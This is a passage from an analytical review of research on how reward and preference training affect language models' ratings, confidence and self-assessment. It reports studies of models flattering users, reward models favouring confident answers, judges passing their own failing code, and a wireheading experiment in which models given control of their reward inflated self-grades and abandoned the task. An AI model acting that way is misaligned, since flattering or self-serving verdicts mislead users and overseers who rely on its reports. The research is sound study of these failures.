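The amplification described in premise 2 applies to whatever the total reward favours, and developers don't train on raters' preferences alone. In the example above, suppose that a program checks the draft and deducts 0.8 from the reward when the model praises a draft that fails the check. Praise for a failing draft then receives 0.3 less reward than criticism, and at b = 4 its share falls from 50% to 23%.

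No such check exists for a story or a research idea. A model rewarded for solving mathematics problems might learn to look for errors, which could make it a stricter judge of other things. But the habit would have to carry over to those other settings, and that is no more certain for strictness than for generosity.

Developers can also discourage flattery through written principles, but the effect depends on the model that interprets them. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy even before the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's constitution for Claude discourages it too, and *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) tested how models apply that document. Three open models ranked responses under its guidance, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum of separately scored behaviours to each model's rankings. The weight on sycophancy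 was negative for GPT-OSS 20B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and positive for Gemma 3 12B, which means Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it.

A badly written rubric can even introduce the bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Claude Opus wrote grading rubrics for attractive values such as supportiveness and social harmony, from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The social harmony rubric still rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model using 20 pairs of rubrics, with one rubric in each pair emphasising a value and the other its opposite.

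After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs, with an average of 39.9%, compared with 36.9% otherwise. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and 1.7 after 500, so it grew with optimisation, as premise 2 predicts. However, the researchers had chosen values that were likely to produce the effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions. A three-point gap is also small for rubrics that openly reward agreement.

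### Verdicts as responses

Premise 3 is close to true by definition. A model uses the same parameters to give a rating of "8 out of 10" as it does to write a recipe or an apology, and training changes all of them together. Evidence is needed to show whether rewarding helpfulness changes the model's ratings.

In experiments by Gaebler and colleagues, changing the reward used in training changed how models rated work. The models rated poems and mathematical solutions on a five-point scale after the user had claimed to like or dislike them. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the response with the highest reward for each prompt. When they increased the penalty on sycophancy, the ratings depended less on the user's opinion in all three models. The effect extended to ratings of arguments, which were not in the training set. A reward for pleasing the user could presumably have the opposite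 effect.

Much of the flattery in ordinary conversation is a judgment of somebody's work. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates praise for the person, for their effort and for what they produced, and finds that excessive praise is mostly of the last kind, such as telling a user that they have given "a strong, nuanced answer". The rate varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning, but in 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7%. The economics and chemistry questions had known answers. If that explains the difference, stories and research ideas should attract excessive praise too, because there is no known answer to check their quality against.

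One could accept premise 3 and still reject the conclusion, because criticism can be the helpful response. A researcher who asks for feedback on a grant application wants to hear about a missing control group before the reviewers notice it. A rater comparing two assessments of the application may well choose the one that points it out. If raters see criticism as a sign of care, training could even make a judge too harsh. That might help explain why eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve models graded Brazilian essays more harshly than people did.

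This works only when the rater can tell that the criticism is correct. In a similar test, Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and used the reward model that had helped to train Claude 2 to score three kinds of reply: a sycophantic one that persuasively agreed with the user's mistake, a bare correction, and a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The sycophantic reply scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up.

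The researchers then generated 4,096 replies to each misconception with a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge of truth could find a truthful reply about 75% of the time, but the reward model selected one only about 25% of the time.

Raters can therefore score criticism as highly as flattery if it comes with reasons they can follow. Such reasons are easy to give when a draft has an obvious mistake, but it is much harder to convince somebody that an idea is unoriginal or that a competent story is dull. A bare score of 4 out of 10 gives no reasons at all. Helpfulness training should distort verdicts of this kind the most, although nobody in these experiments measured bare scores of originality.

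### When there is no user to please

A model rewarded for praising users' drafts could become lenient in general, or it could become sycophantic and praise drafts only when that would please the person asking. Both habits earn the same reward in conversation, and both would lead the model to praise a user who claims to have made a scientific discovery. But if a program sends the model anonymous research ideas to score, only leniency would inflate the scores. Premise 4 therefore requires that training produce at least some leniency.

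Models adjust how much they agree depending on the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user before a message that invited unwarranted agreement. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone other than the user had little effect, and a long conversation about unrelated science and mathematics reduced inappropriate agreement by about 1.5 points. If agreement depends this much on the user, some of it should disappear when there is no user.

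Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement and 34% of messages from users who didn't. These figures can't settle the matter, because every message came from a user with an opinion.

The comparisons by Bharadwaj and colleagues come closer to a setting without a user. The model evaluators chose between two replies to somebody else's question, so their choice could not flatter anyone, yet they favoured the flattering reply far more often than people did. A preference for flattery can evidently affect a model's judgements of text as well as its conversation. But choosing the more flattering of two replies is different from giving an anonymous essay too high a mark. The experiment also doesn't show where the preference came from, which would require comparing base models with their chat versions.

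A model in an automated pipeline may also have someone to please, because the developer's prompt usually indicates what kind of answer the developer wants. The AI Scientist's reviewer, for example, is instructed to give bad scores when it is unsure. A model eager to please would follow that instruction and score harshly, even if it would have praised the same paper to its author. In that case helpfulness training would produce a harsh judge, and the low scores would not show that the training had failed to make the model eager to please.

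## What happens to self-assessment when models are trained on rewards

Several groups have tested whether training inflates the judgements of small open models, either by comparing published checkpoints or by running the training themselves. Most measured the models' stated confidence in their answers, because overconfidence is easy to check against an answer key. Far fewer experiments have had a model grade its own work.

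### Confidence before and after preference training

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints of two models: Meta's supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF, and the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. Each model answered multiple-choice common-sense questions, then rated its "confidence in the accuracy or helpfulness" of each answer from 0 to 10. Because the prompt mentions helpfulness, the rating is partly a grade of the model's own work, not just an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

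Before preference training, the ratings covered a fairly broad range. Afterwards they bunched at the top of the scale in both pairs, and the researchers report the same tendency on five other sets of questions.

This bunching doesn't prove that preference training made the models more overconfident, because a model that gets more answers right should also be more confident. Leng and colleagues ran their own RLHF training on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and say it worsened calibration. However, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 13 of their 24 comparisons with the starting checkpoint, including nine of the twelve for Llama.

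Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how mean confidence changed. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. When Llama answered the common-sense questions directly, RLHF raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% and its implied mean confidence from 92.6% to 93.7%. Overconfidence fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

None of the prompts in this training run asked for a confidence rating. In a second run, the researchers added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model, so the ratings could now affect the reward. The results for Llama's direct answers on two sets of questions show how much difference this made:

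| | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common misconceptions** | | | |
| Before RLHF | 41.1% | 0.461 | 87.3% |
| After ordinary RLHF | 46.5% | 0.425 | 89.0% |
| After RLHF with rating requests | 44.1% | 0.548 | 98.8% |
| **Professional knowledge** | | | |
| Before RLHF | 48.0% | 0.431 | 91.1% |
| After ordinary RLHF | 50.5% | 0.408 | 91.2% |
| After RLHF with rating requests | 50.1% | 0.495 | 99.6% |

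Ordinary RLHF barely changed the implied confidence. When the reward model also scored its self-ratings, Llama rated nearly all its answers close to the maximum, although about half were wrong.

Mistral changed much less. On the questions about misconceptions, its implied confidence was 91.6% after ordinary RLHF and 92.4% after RLHF with rating requests. The researchers trained Mistral with a KL penalty five times as strong and a learning rate one-fifth as high, so this fits the argument that optimisation amplifies whatever earns reward. But Mistral also had a different reward model, which could equally explain the smaller change.

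### The same answer with a different confidence score

Leng and colleagues suspected that reward models favour responses that state high confidence, whatever their quality. They tested this on RewardBench, a public collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They added a request for a confidence rating to every prompt and made two copies of each response, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. The copies were otherwise identical, so any consistent preference between them had to come from the confidence score.

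They report detailed results for ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and Tulu 2 DPO, a language model whose probabilities can also be used as rewards because it was trained with DPO.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better response: high score preferred to low | 2,884 to 89 | 1,780 to 1,205 |
| Worse response: high score preferred to low | 2,598 to 374 | 1,755 to 1,222 |
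| Worse response with high score preferred to better with low | 1,754 to 1,198 | 1,063 to 1,922 |
| No scores: worse response preferred to better | 231 to 2,737 | 745 to 2,240 |

ArmoRM favoured the high score on 97% of the better responses and 87% of the worse ones. Tulu's bias was much weaker and hardly depended on the quality of the response, at 60% and 59%. The scores could also make ArmoRM switch from the better response to the worse one. It preferred the worse response only 8% of the time without scores, but 59% of the time when the worse response had a high score and the better one a low score.

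Preferring high confidence on a good answer may be sensible. That preference is harder to defend on the worse response, but the worse response isn't always wrong. One of these responses is a short, reasonable explanation of how to clean a car, for which a confidence of 2 out of 10 would be strange. The 87% figure therefore overstates how often ArmoRM rewarded unjustified confidence.

The bias also depends on the prompt. All 15 reward models in the study favoured high scores when the prompt asked for a rating. Without that request, ArmoRM's preference for high scores shrank to 61% on the better responses and 53% on the worse ones, and one model, StableLM 2 12B, preferred low scores. Preference datasets seldom contain prompts that ask for a numerical rating, which may be why ordinary RLHF had so little effect on Llama's confidence, even though its reward model strongly favoured high scores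 when the prompt asked for a rating.

When the researchers retrained the reward model to prefer low scores on worse responses and repeated the run with rating requests, the ECE was lower in all 24 comparisons. This is the best evidence that the original reward model caused the problem, and it shows that a reward which favours high self-ratings can produce them. It doesn't show that human raters wanted such ratings, since nobody asked them to choose between a low self-rating and a high one.

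### Estimating success and failure

A model might also be too optimistic about plans and projects that it had no part in. Such estimates usually can't be checked against a correct answer, so in *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. They describe a situation, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop considering online sales, and ask for the probability of success in one conversation and the probability of failure in another. The two should add up to 100%.

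Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

For example, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the Skew is 72 − 80 = −8. But GPT-5.4's average Skew over all 60 situations was +10.0.

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of the 16 models, 14 were optimistic, with Skews from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. When a situation stated the probability, the models repeated it and the Skew was zero.

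The word "optimistic" is misleading here, because the formula can be rewritten as

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping the two answers doesn't change the Skew. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% has a Skew of +10, and so does a model that gives success 40% and failure 70%. A model that gives success 80% and failure 20% for a venture with even odds is optimistic, but its Skew is zero. A positive Skew shows that the model tends to give too high a probability to whichever outcome the question names.

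The paper's breakdown of six models confirms that this matters in practice. GPT-5.4-mini's average estimates were 57.3% for success and 55.8% for failure, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as joint inflation. Haiku's were 49.8% for success and 56.4% for failure, so it counts as optimistic even though its failure estimate was higher. Sonnet counts as pessimistic, although the gap between its estimates was slightly smaller, at 43.4% for success and 48.9% for failure.

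Skew is still useful for testing whether training changes a model's probability judgements, and the benchmark includes eleven pairs of base models and their chat versions.

| Model | Base Skew | Chat Skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
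| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

All four Llama models moved in the direction the paper calls optimistic, and all five Qwen models moved the other way. Two of the Qwen models ended up further from zero than they started, although the paper summarises the Qwen result as a reduction in bias.

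Some base models often failed to answer in the required format. Only 58–63% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models were readable, and only about 11% of those from Mistral's, so Mistral's result means little. At least 91% of the answers from each of the other base models were readable, including the two smaller Llama models. These moved in the same direction as the larger ones, so missing answers probably don't explain the Llama pattern.

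The Qwen models' estimates fell between the base and chat versions, which suggests that training a model to be helpful doesn't always inflate its estimates. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's developers gave more weight to helpfulness in the preference stage, while Qwen's gave more weight to truthfulness. The comparison can't test this, because the two versions differ by all the training done after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning.

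The researchers also looked for sycophancy by replacing "a person" in the description with "you" or "your friend". This changed the Skew of the two models they tested by less than two points. Someone considering a plan presumably hopes it will work, so this is some evidence against flattery as the cause, although the user never expressed that hope.

Another of their tests shows that the Skew depends heavily on what a model is asked to rate. Seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative, in ten situations. The Skew was negative for six of the seven. Llama 3.3 70B had a Skew of +13.1 for probabilities but −69.6 for recommendations, so its two recommendation ratings added up to only about 30 out of a possible 200. A model that inflates probabilities may therefore give low ratings when asked for other judgments.

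None of the benchmark's situations involve text the model wrote. The benchmark can show that training changes how models estimate probabilities, but it provides no evidence about self-preference or self-attribution bias.

### When a model's grade becomes its reward

In the experiments so far, the model's verdict affected its reward only indirectly, if at all. Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when the verdict affects the reward directly in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means gaining reward by tampering with the measurement instead of doing the task.

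The paper begins with a lemma about what an ideal learner would do. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that honest work earns at most r on average, where r is below 1, and that tampering always earns 1. Tampering then beats honest work by at least 1 − r on average at every step. Honest work can't make up the loss later, because tampering earns the full reward at every later step too. If the best honest summary would earn 0.3, each honest attempt gives up at least 0.7.

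A model that sets its own reward can tamper simply by giving itself full marks. The lemma says that this is the best policy, but it doesn't say whether training will find it. Africa and Ting therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B under three conditions:

- **Control:** the model does the task, and an external score of its answer sets the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also grades its answer, but the external score still sets the reward.
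- **Selfgrade:** the model grades its answer, and that grade is the reward.

The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarised a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The measure of interest is

grade inflation = mean self-grade − mean accuracy

For summaries, "accuracy" is a ROUGE score, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary.

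Under Selfgrade, inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with roughly 0.20 in the control condition. The reward no longer depended on the summary, so Llama mostly stopped doing the task. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can learn to do both.

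In the Honest condition, where the grades no longer set the reward, inflation was about 0.55 on summaries and close to zero or negative on arithmetic and film reviews. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same grading prompts, so the extra inflation under Selfgrade came from the link between grade and reward.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was greatest for summaries because the task is ambiguous. Honest work then offers a low or uncertain reward, which makes claiming full marks more attractive early in training. Another, simpler reason is that inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can have an inflation of at most 0.2, even if it always gives itself full marks. Summaries have very low ROUGE scores, which leaves far more room for inflation.

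The remaining 0.55 has a similar problem. A decent summary worded differently from the reference may score 0.20 on ROUGE, so a model that grades it 0.75 would show an inflation of 0.55. The paper calls this baseline overconfidence, but a human reader might also give that summary 0.75. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is more reliable because both figures use ROUGE, though some of it probably reflects poorer summaries under Selfgrade rather than higher grades.

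Separating the grade from the reward clearly helped, at least for these two small models. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might still inflate their grades if they recognised that good grades affect whether people deploy them, but their experiment doesn't test this.

No human preferences were involved, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about helpfulness training. Ordinary preference training is closer to the Honest condition, because something other than the model's own assessment sets the reward. The second training run by Leng and colleagues falls in between, because Llama's confidence rating didn't set its reward, but the reward model gave more reward for a high rating. Llama's ratings rose almost to the maximum.

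### Rewards for correct answers can raise confidence too

Raters' preference for confident answers is probably not the only cause of overconfidence, because training on verifiable rewards can increase it too. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward based only on whether its answers were correct. On competition problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The overconfident part of its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

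Part of the rise in confidence is to be expected. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones, making right answers more common also makes high confidence more common. In the ideal solution for preference training, all right answers to a question would get the same reward, and training would raise their probabilities by the same factor. The mix of confidence levels among right answers would stay the same, so for that question

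change in mean confidence = (mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong) × change in accuracy

Suppose a model states 92% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. If training raises its accuracy by 20 percentage points, its mean confidence rises by only 1.4 points (7% of 20), so its overconfidence should shrink.

Something else must have happened to Qwen3-8B. Ma and colleagues point out that a model can maximise its reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response, and they argue that this extreme certainty carries over to similar problems where the model's answer is wrong. This collapse onto one response is not inevitable, although their proof treats it as such, because spreading the probability over several correct responses would earn the same reward.

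They also derive a conflict between accuracy and calibration. They show that in an overconfident model, the changes that improve accuracy also raise confidence, while calibration calls for lowering it. This derivation leaves out that higher accuracy by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The measured rise in overconfidence is stronger evidence than either theoretical argument, though it comes from one model and one set of problems.

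*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods more directly by fine-tuning one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in three ways on the same data, which covered seven benchmark tasks and versions of them in which the model evaluates its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, with an average ECE of 0.034. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy, and DPO followed a similar pattern. Whether the model learned from examples, rather than from rewards or comparisons, apparently mattered more here than whether the reward came from a preference.

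However, supervised fine-tuning isn't always harmless. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, from its base version through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards. The model's probabilities for the first piece of text in its answers became more concentrated at every stage, starting with supervised fine-tuning. Someone comparing only the base and final versions could easily have blamed DPO for all of the change. The model uses these probabilities to choose its words, and they can differ from the confidence it states.

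A model that is too confident on average can still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which makes its confidence useful. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared three training methods and found that reinforcement learning produced the confidence signal that best identified reliable solutions among completed attempts.

Developers can try to correct overconfidence by including it in the reward. One such reward, which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examines, is

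reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with 95% confidence earns −0.90, while a wrong answer with 40% confidence earns −0.16, so caution pays when the model is wrong. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model actually produces. If the model says 95% in every attempt, training never sees the better reward for saying 40%. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), stated confidence stays concentrated on a few values after this kind of training, and right and wrong answers share them.

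### Checkpoints as judges of novelty

The most relevant experiment would have model checkpoints from before and after preference training rate the novelty of the same research ideas, then compare their ratings with those of experts. As of October 2026, no published study is known to have done this.

The nearest match is *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which used base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B as judges in three fields. The table shows how much better the instruction-tuned version performed than the base version on the study's measure when each judge had instructions optimised for it.

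| Field | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Public comments on proposed rules | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Creative writing | +0.07 | 0.00 |

In this test, training after the base stage improved the judges or left them about the same. This doesn't rule out leniency, since a lenient judge can still rank work correctly. Base models are also awkward to use for comparison, because the study's base judges tended to give every item a similar score, and rewriting their instructions mostly failed to change this. If a chat model gave higher ratings than such a judge, the difference might come from having learned to use the scale rather than from leniency.

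Recent studies of novelty ratings compare finished models, prompts or search methods instead. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that no model it tested correctly identified any idea in the lowest novelty category, and it suggests that the models look for signs of novelty to satisfy the user. That would fit the helpfulness hypothesis, but the pull towards medium novelty in *Think-Probe-Respond* would also keep ideas out of the lowest category, even if the models weren't trying to satisfy the user. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) points to search results as another possible cause. In some cases, a judge correctly dismissed a model-written idea from its own knowledge, then called it novel after reading search results. The judge's training was the same both times, so the search results must have changed the verdict.

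## Why models rate their own work higher

Most studies of self-preference use finished chat models, so finding that these models favour their own work doesn't show that helpfulness training is the cause. A model could favour its own answer without any reward for pleasing people. The answer might be better, or the question might be too hard for the model to judge. The model might also find the style familiar or recognise the text as its own. The conversation can also present the work as the model's own, as when a user asks an assistant to grade what it has just written.

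### Better answers and harder questions

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, and Chen and colleagues argued that much of the self-preference of strong models reflects better answers. Roytburg and colleagues separate the deserved part from the rest. If a is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better than the competing one, then

bias = (1 − a) × P(chooses own | own is worse) − a × P(chooses other | own is better)

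Suppose a judge's own answer is better on 80% of questions, and the judge chooses it on 95% of those questions and on 60% of the rest. The judge then chooses its own answer on 88% of all questions, so its bias is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The suspicious 60% comes entirely from questions on which the judge itself had given the worse answer, so those questions may simply be too hard for it to judge. Roytburg and colleagues therefore subtract the probability that the judge gives to other models' losing answers to the same question. They call this probability the evaluator-quality baseline. An answer key determines which answers lost. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and if several other models' answers lost, the researchers average the probabilities for those answers.

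The mean difference over all such questions is the judge's excess preference for itself. Both probabilities come from the same question, so a hard question raises both and its effect on the difference mostly cancels out. A paired t-test, which divides the mean difference by √(variance of the differences / number of questions), shows whether chance could explain it.

The table shows results for eight of the eleven judges on MATH500, a set of math problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The averages cover all eleven judges.

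| Judge | MATH500: probability for own losing answer | MATH500: excess | MMLU: probability for own losing answer | MMLU: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.1% | −1.5 | 53.9% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7% | +9.4 | 52.8% | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.7% | −2.8 | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.1% | +12.4 | 67.6% | +17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | +20.0 | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | −4.7 | 35.5% | +0.3 |
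| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.3% | −2.1 | 46.8% | +7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Average of eleven | 39.4% | +2.0 | 49.1% | +6.9 |

On MATH500, self-preference barely exceeded the baseline on average, and the excess was statistically significant for only two of the eleven judges. On MMLU, it was significant for seven. Roytburg and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, the baseline accounts for 89.6% of the self-preference measured on losing answers.

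Some of the MATH500 results are too uncertain to count as evidence of no bias. For example, Qwen2.5 7B's excess of 9.4 points narrowly missed significance, and it was based on only 29 questions. But seven of the eleven estimates were below zero, so small samples can't be the only reason so few were significant.

The baseline also assumes that two losing answers are about equally bad, although one could be a plausible slip and the other nonsense. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only answers with the same wrong result as the judge's, and again using only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. They regard the results as consistent, but the size of the excess sometimes changed a lot, so the figures for individual models are rough. For example, Llama 3.3 70B's average excess over MATH500, MMLU and a programming set was 4 points with all the models, 2 with the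 closest two and 13 with matching wrong answers.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so Roytburg and colleagues borrowed a method from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which three other models vote on which response is better. More of the effect remained on these tasks. When comparing how truthful two responses were, all three judges still showed an excess of 9 to 12 points. This is weaker evidence than the MMLU result because the judge may have different standards from the three voting models.

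To further support uncertainty as the cause, the researchers report that a judge's votes have similar entropy whether the losing answer is its own or another model's. Entropy measures how undecided a vote is and is highest at 50%. But it is the same at 40% as at 60%, so it can't show which answer the judge favors.

### Criteria that a program can check

Vague questions such as "which answer is better?" leave plenty of room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether precise criteria remove it. Twelve models wrote responses and then judged everyone's responses one criterion at a time. A program had already determined which criteria each response met, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether some code passed a particular test. The researchers then calculated

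ratio = share of own failures wrongly passed / average share of unrelated models' failures wrongly passed

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 1.5 means the judge is 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as passed when the response is its own.

On IFEval, a test of following instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two significantly. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, eight were significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ratios of 1.7 and 1.8. GPT-5's was 20, because it wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed.

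GPT-5 rarely fails these tests, so its remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot than a weak model's. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping programs according to how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the groups and fell to zero in the easiest one. They also compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, on tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio was about 5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and 12 against Qwen3 235B. Subtle mistakes seem to explain much but not all of the ratio of 20.

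GPT-5 could also misread a problem when it writes a program, then misread it the same way when it judges that program, so that the program looks correct. Another model's program may fail the same test for a reason that GPT-5 can see. That would produce a high ratio without any favouritism, and neither of these checks rules it out. Roytburg and colleagues' comparison of matching wrong answers comes closer to ruling it out, and in that comparison the excess for Llama 3.3 70B grew rather than disappearing.

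HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has more subjective criteria, and a majority vote of five models served as the reference. After correction for each judge's average generosity, GPT-5's scores for itself were about 4.6 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B's were 10.9 points too high. But two Llama 4 models were 0.7 and 0.8 times as likely to wrongly pass their own failures as those of unrelated models.

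### Familiar text

A model writes by choosing words that it considers likely, so its own text should seem less surprising to it than someone else's. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a model assigns to the n successive pieces of a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4, for example, has a perplexity of 4 on that text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in 2024 that model judges favour text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. Self-preference would then be a side effect, because a model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model.

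If familiarity were the whole explanation, a judge would treat its own text like any other text it finds equally familiar. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine judges whose probabilities they could read, sorting all the responses into four groups by perplexity for each judge. In the most familiar group, the ratio was still 1.48 for programs, but only 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain the effect for programs, while little of the effect remained in that group on the other two benchmarks.

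This test is not very precise because a group containing a quarter of all responses is broad, and the judge's own responses may still be the most familiar ones in it. The judges' own responses also seldom fell into the other three groups, so the ratios for those groups are unreliable.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided differences in writing style by having models choose prewritten sentences instead of writing their own. Each of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose 20 of 200 sentences about a story's events, characters, setting and style, and repeated this 30 times. Their choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model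 had made them.

Seven judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

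This is also evidence against the idea that preference training causes self-preference by giving a model the same tastes for writing and judging. The models' choices reflected consistent tastes, but on average the models didn't score their own choices higher than the adjustments predicted. However, when the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them, it varied by roughly half a point, so some judges may favour their own selections while others mark them down.

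### Recognising its own work

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own news summaries. They also found that models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more strongly. This suggested that models favour their own work because they recognise it.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better. When a judge's own summary was the worse one, the judge gave it a 47–50% probability of being better. But the judges gave other models' losing summaries about 18–23 percentage points more than their own. This result removes the evidence that these judges overrated their summaries. It doesn't prove that they underrate their own work, because the models compared with GPT-4 included newer ones,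 such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose losing summaries may still have been better than GPT-4's.

Recognition looks more important for programs. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each response. For the judges' own programs, the ratio was 1.88 when they recognised the work and 0.72 when they didn't. On HealthBench the figures were 1.01 and 0.78, and on IFEval they were too close to tell apart.

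These results don't show that recognition causes the higher marks. A judge might attribute a program to itself because the program looks competent, then pass it for the same reason. To rule this out, researchers need to keep the work the same and change its apparent author.

### When the conversation presents work as the model's own

Khullar and colleagues did this with patches, which are small changes to a program's code, for real software bugs. A test suite determined whether each patch worked, and a model rated its correctness. To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, the researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC):

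AUROC = P(a random working patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one)

A tie counts as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a judge that rates every working patch above every failing one scores 1.

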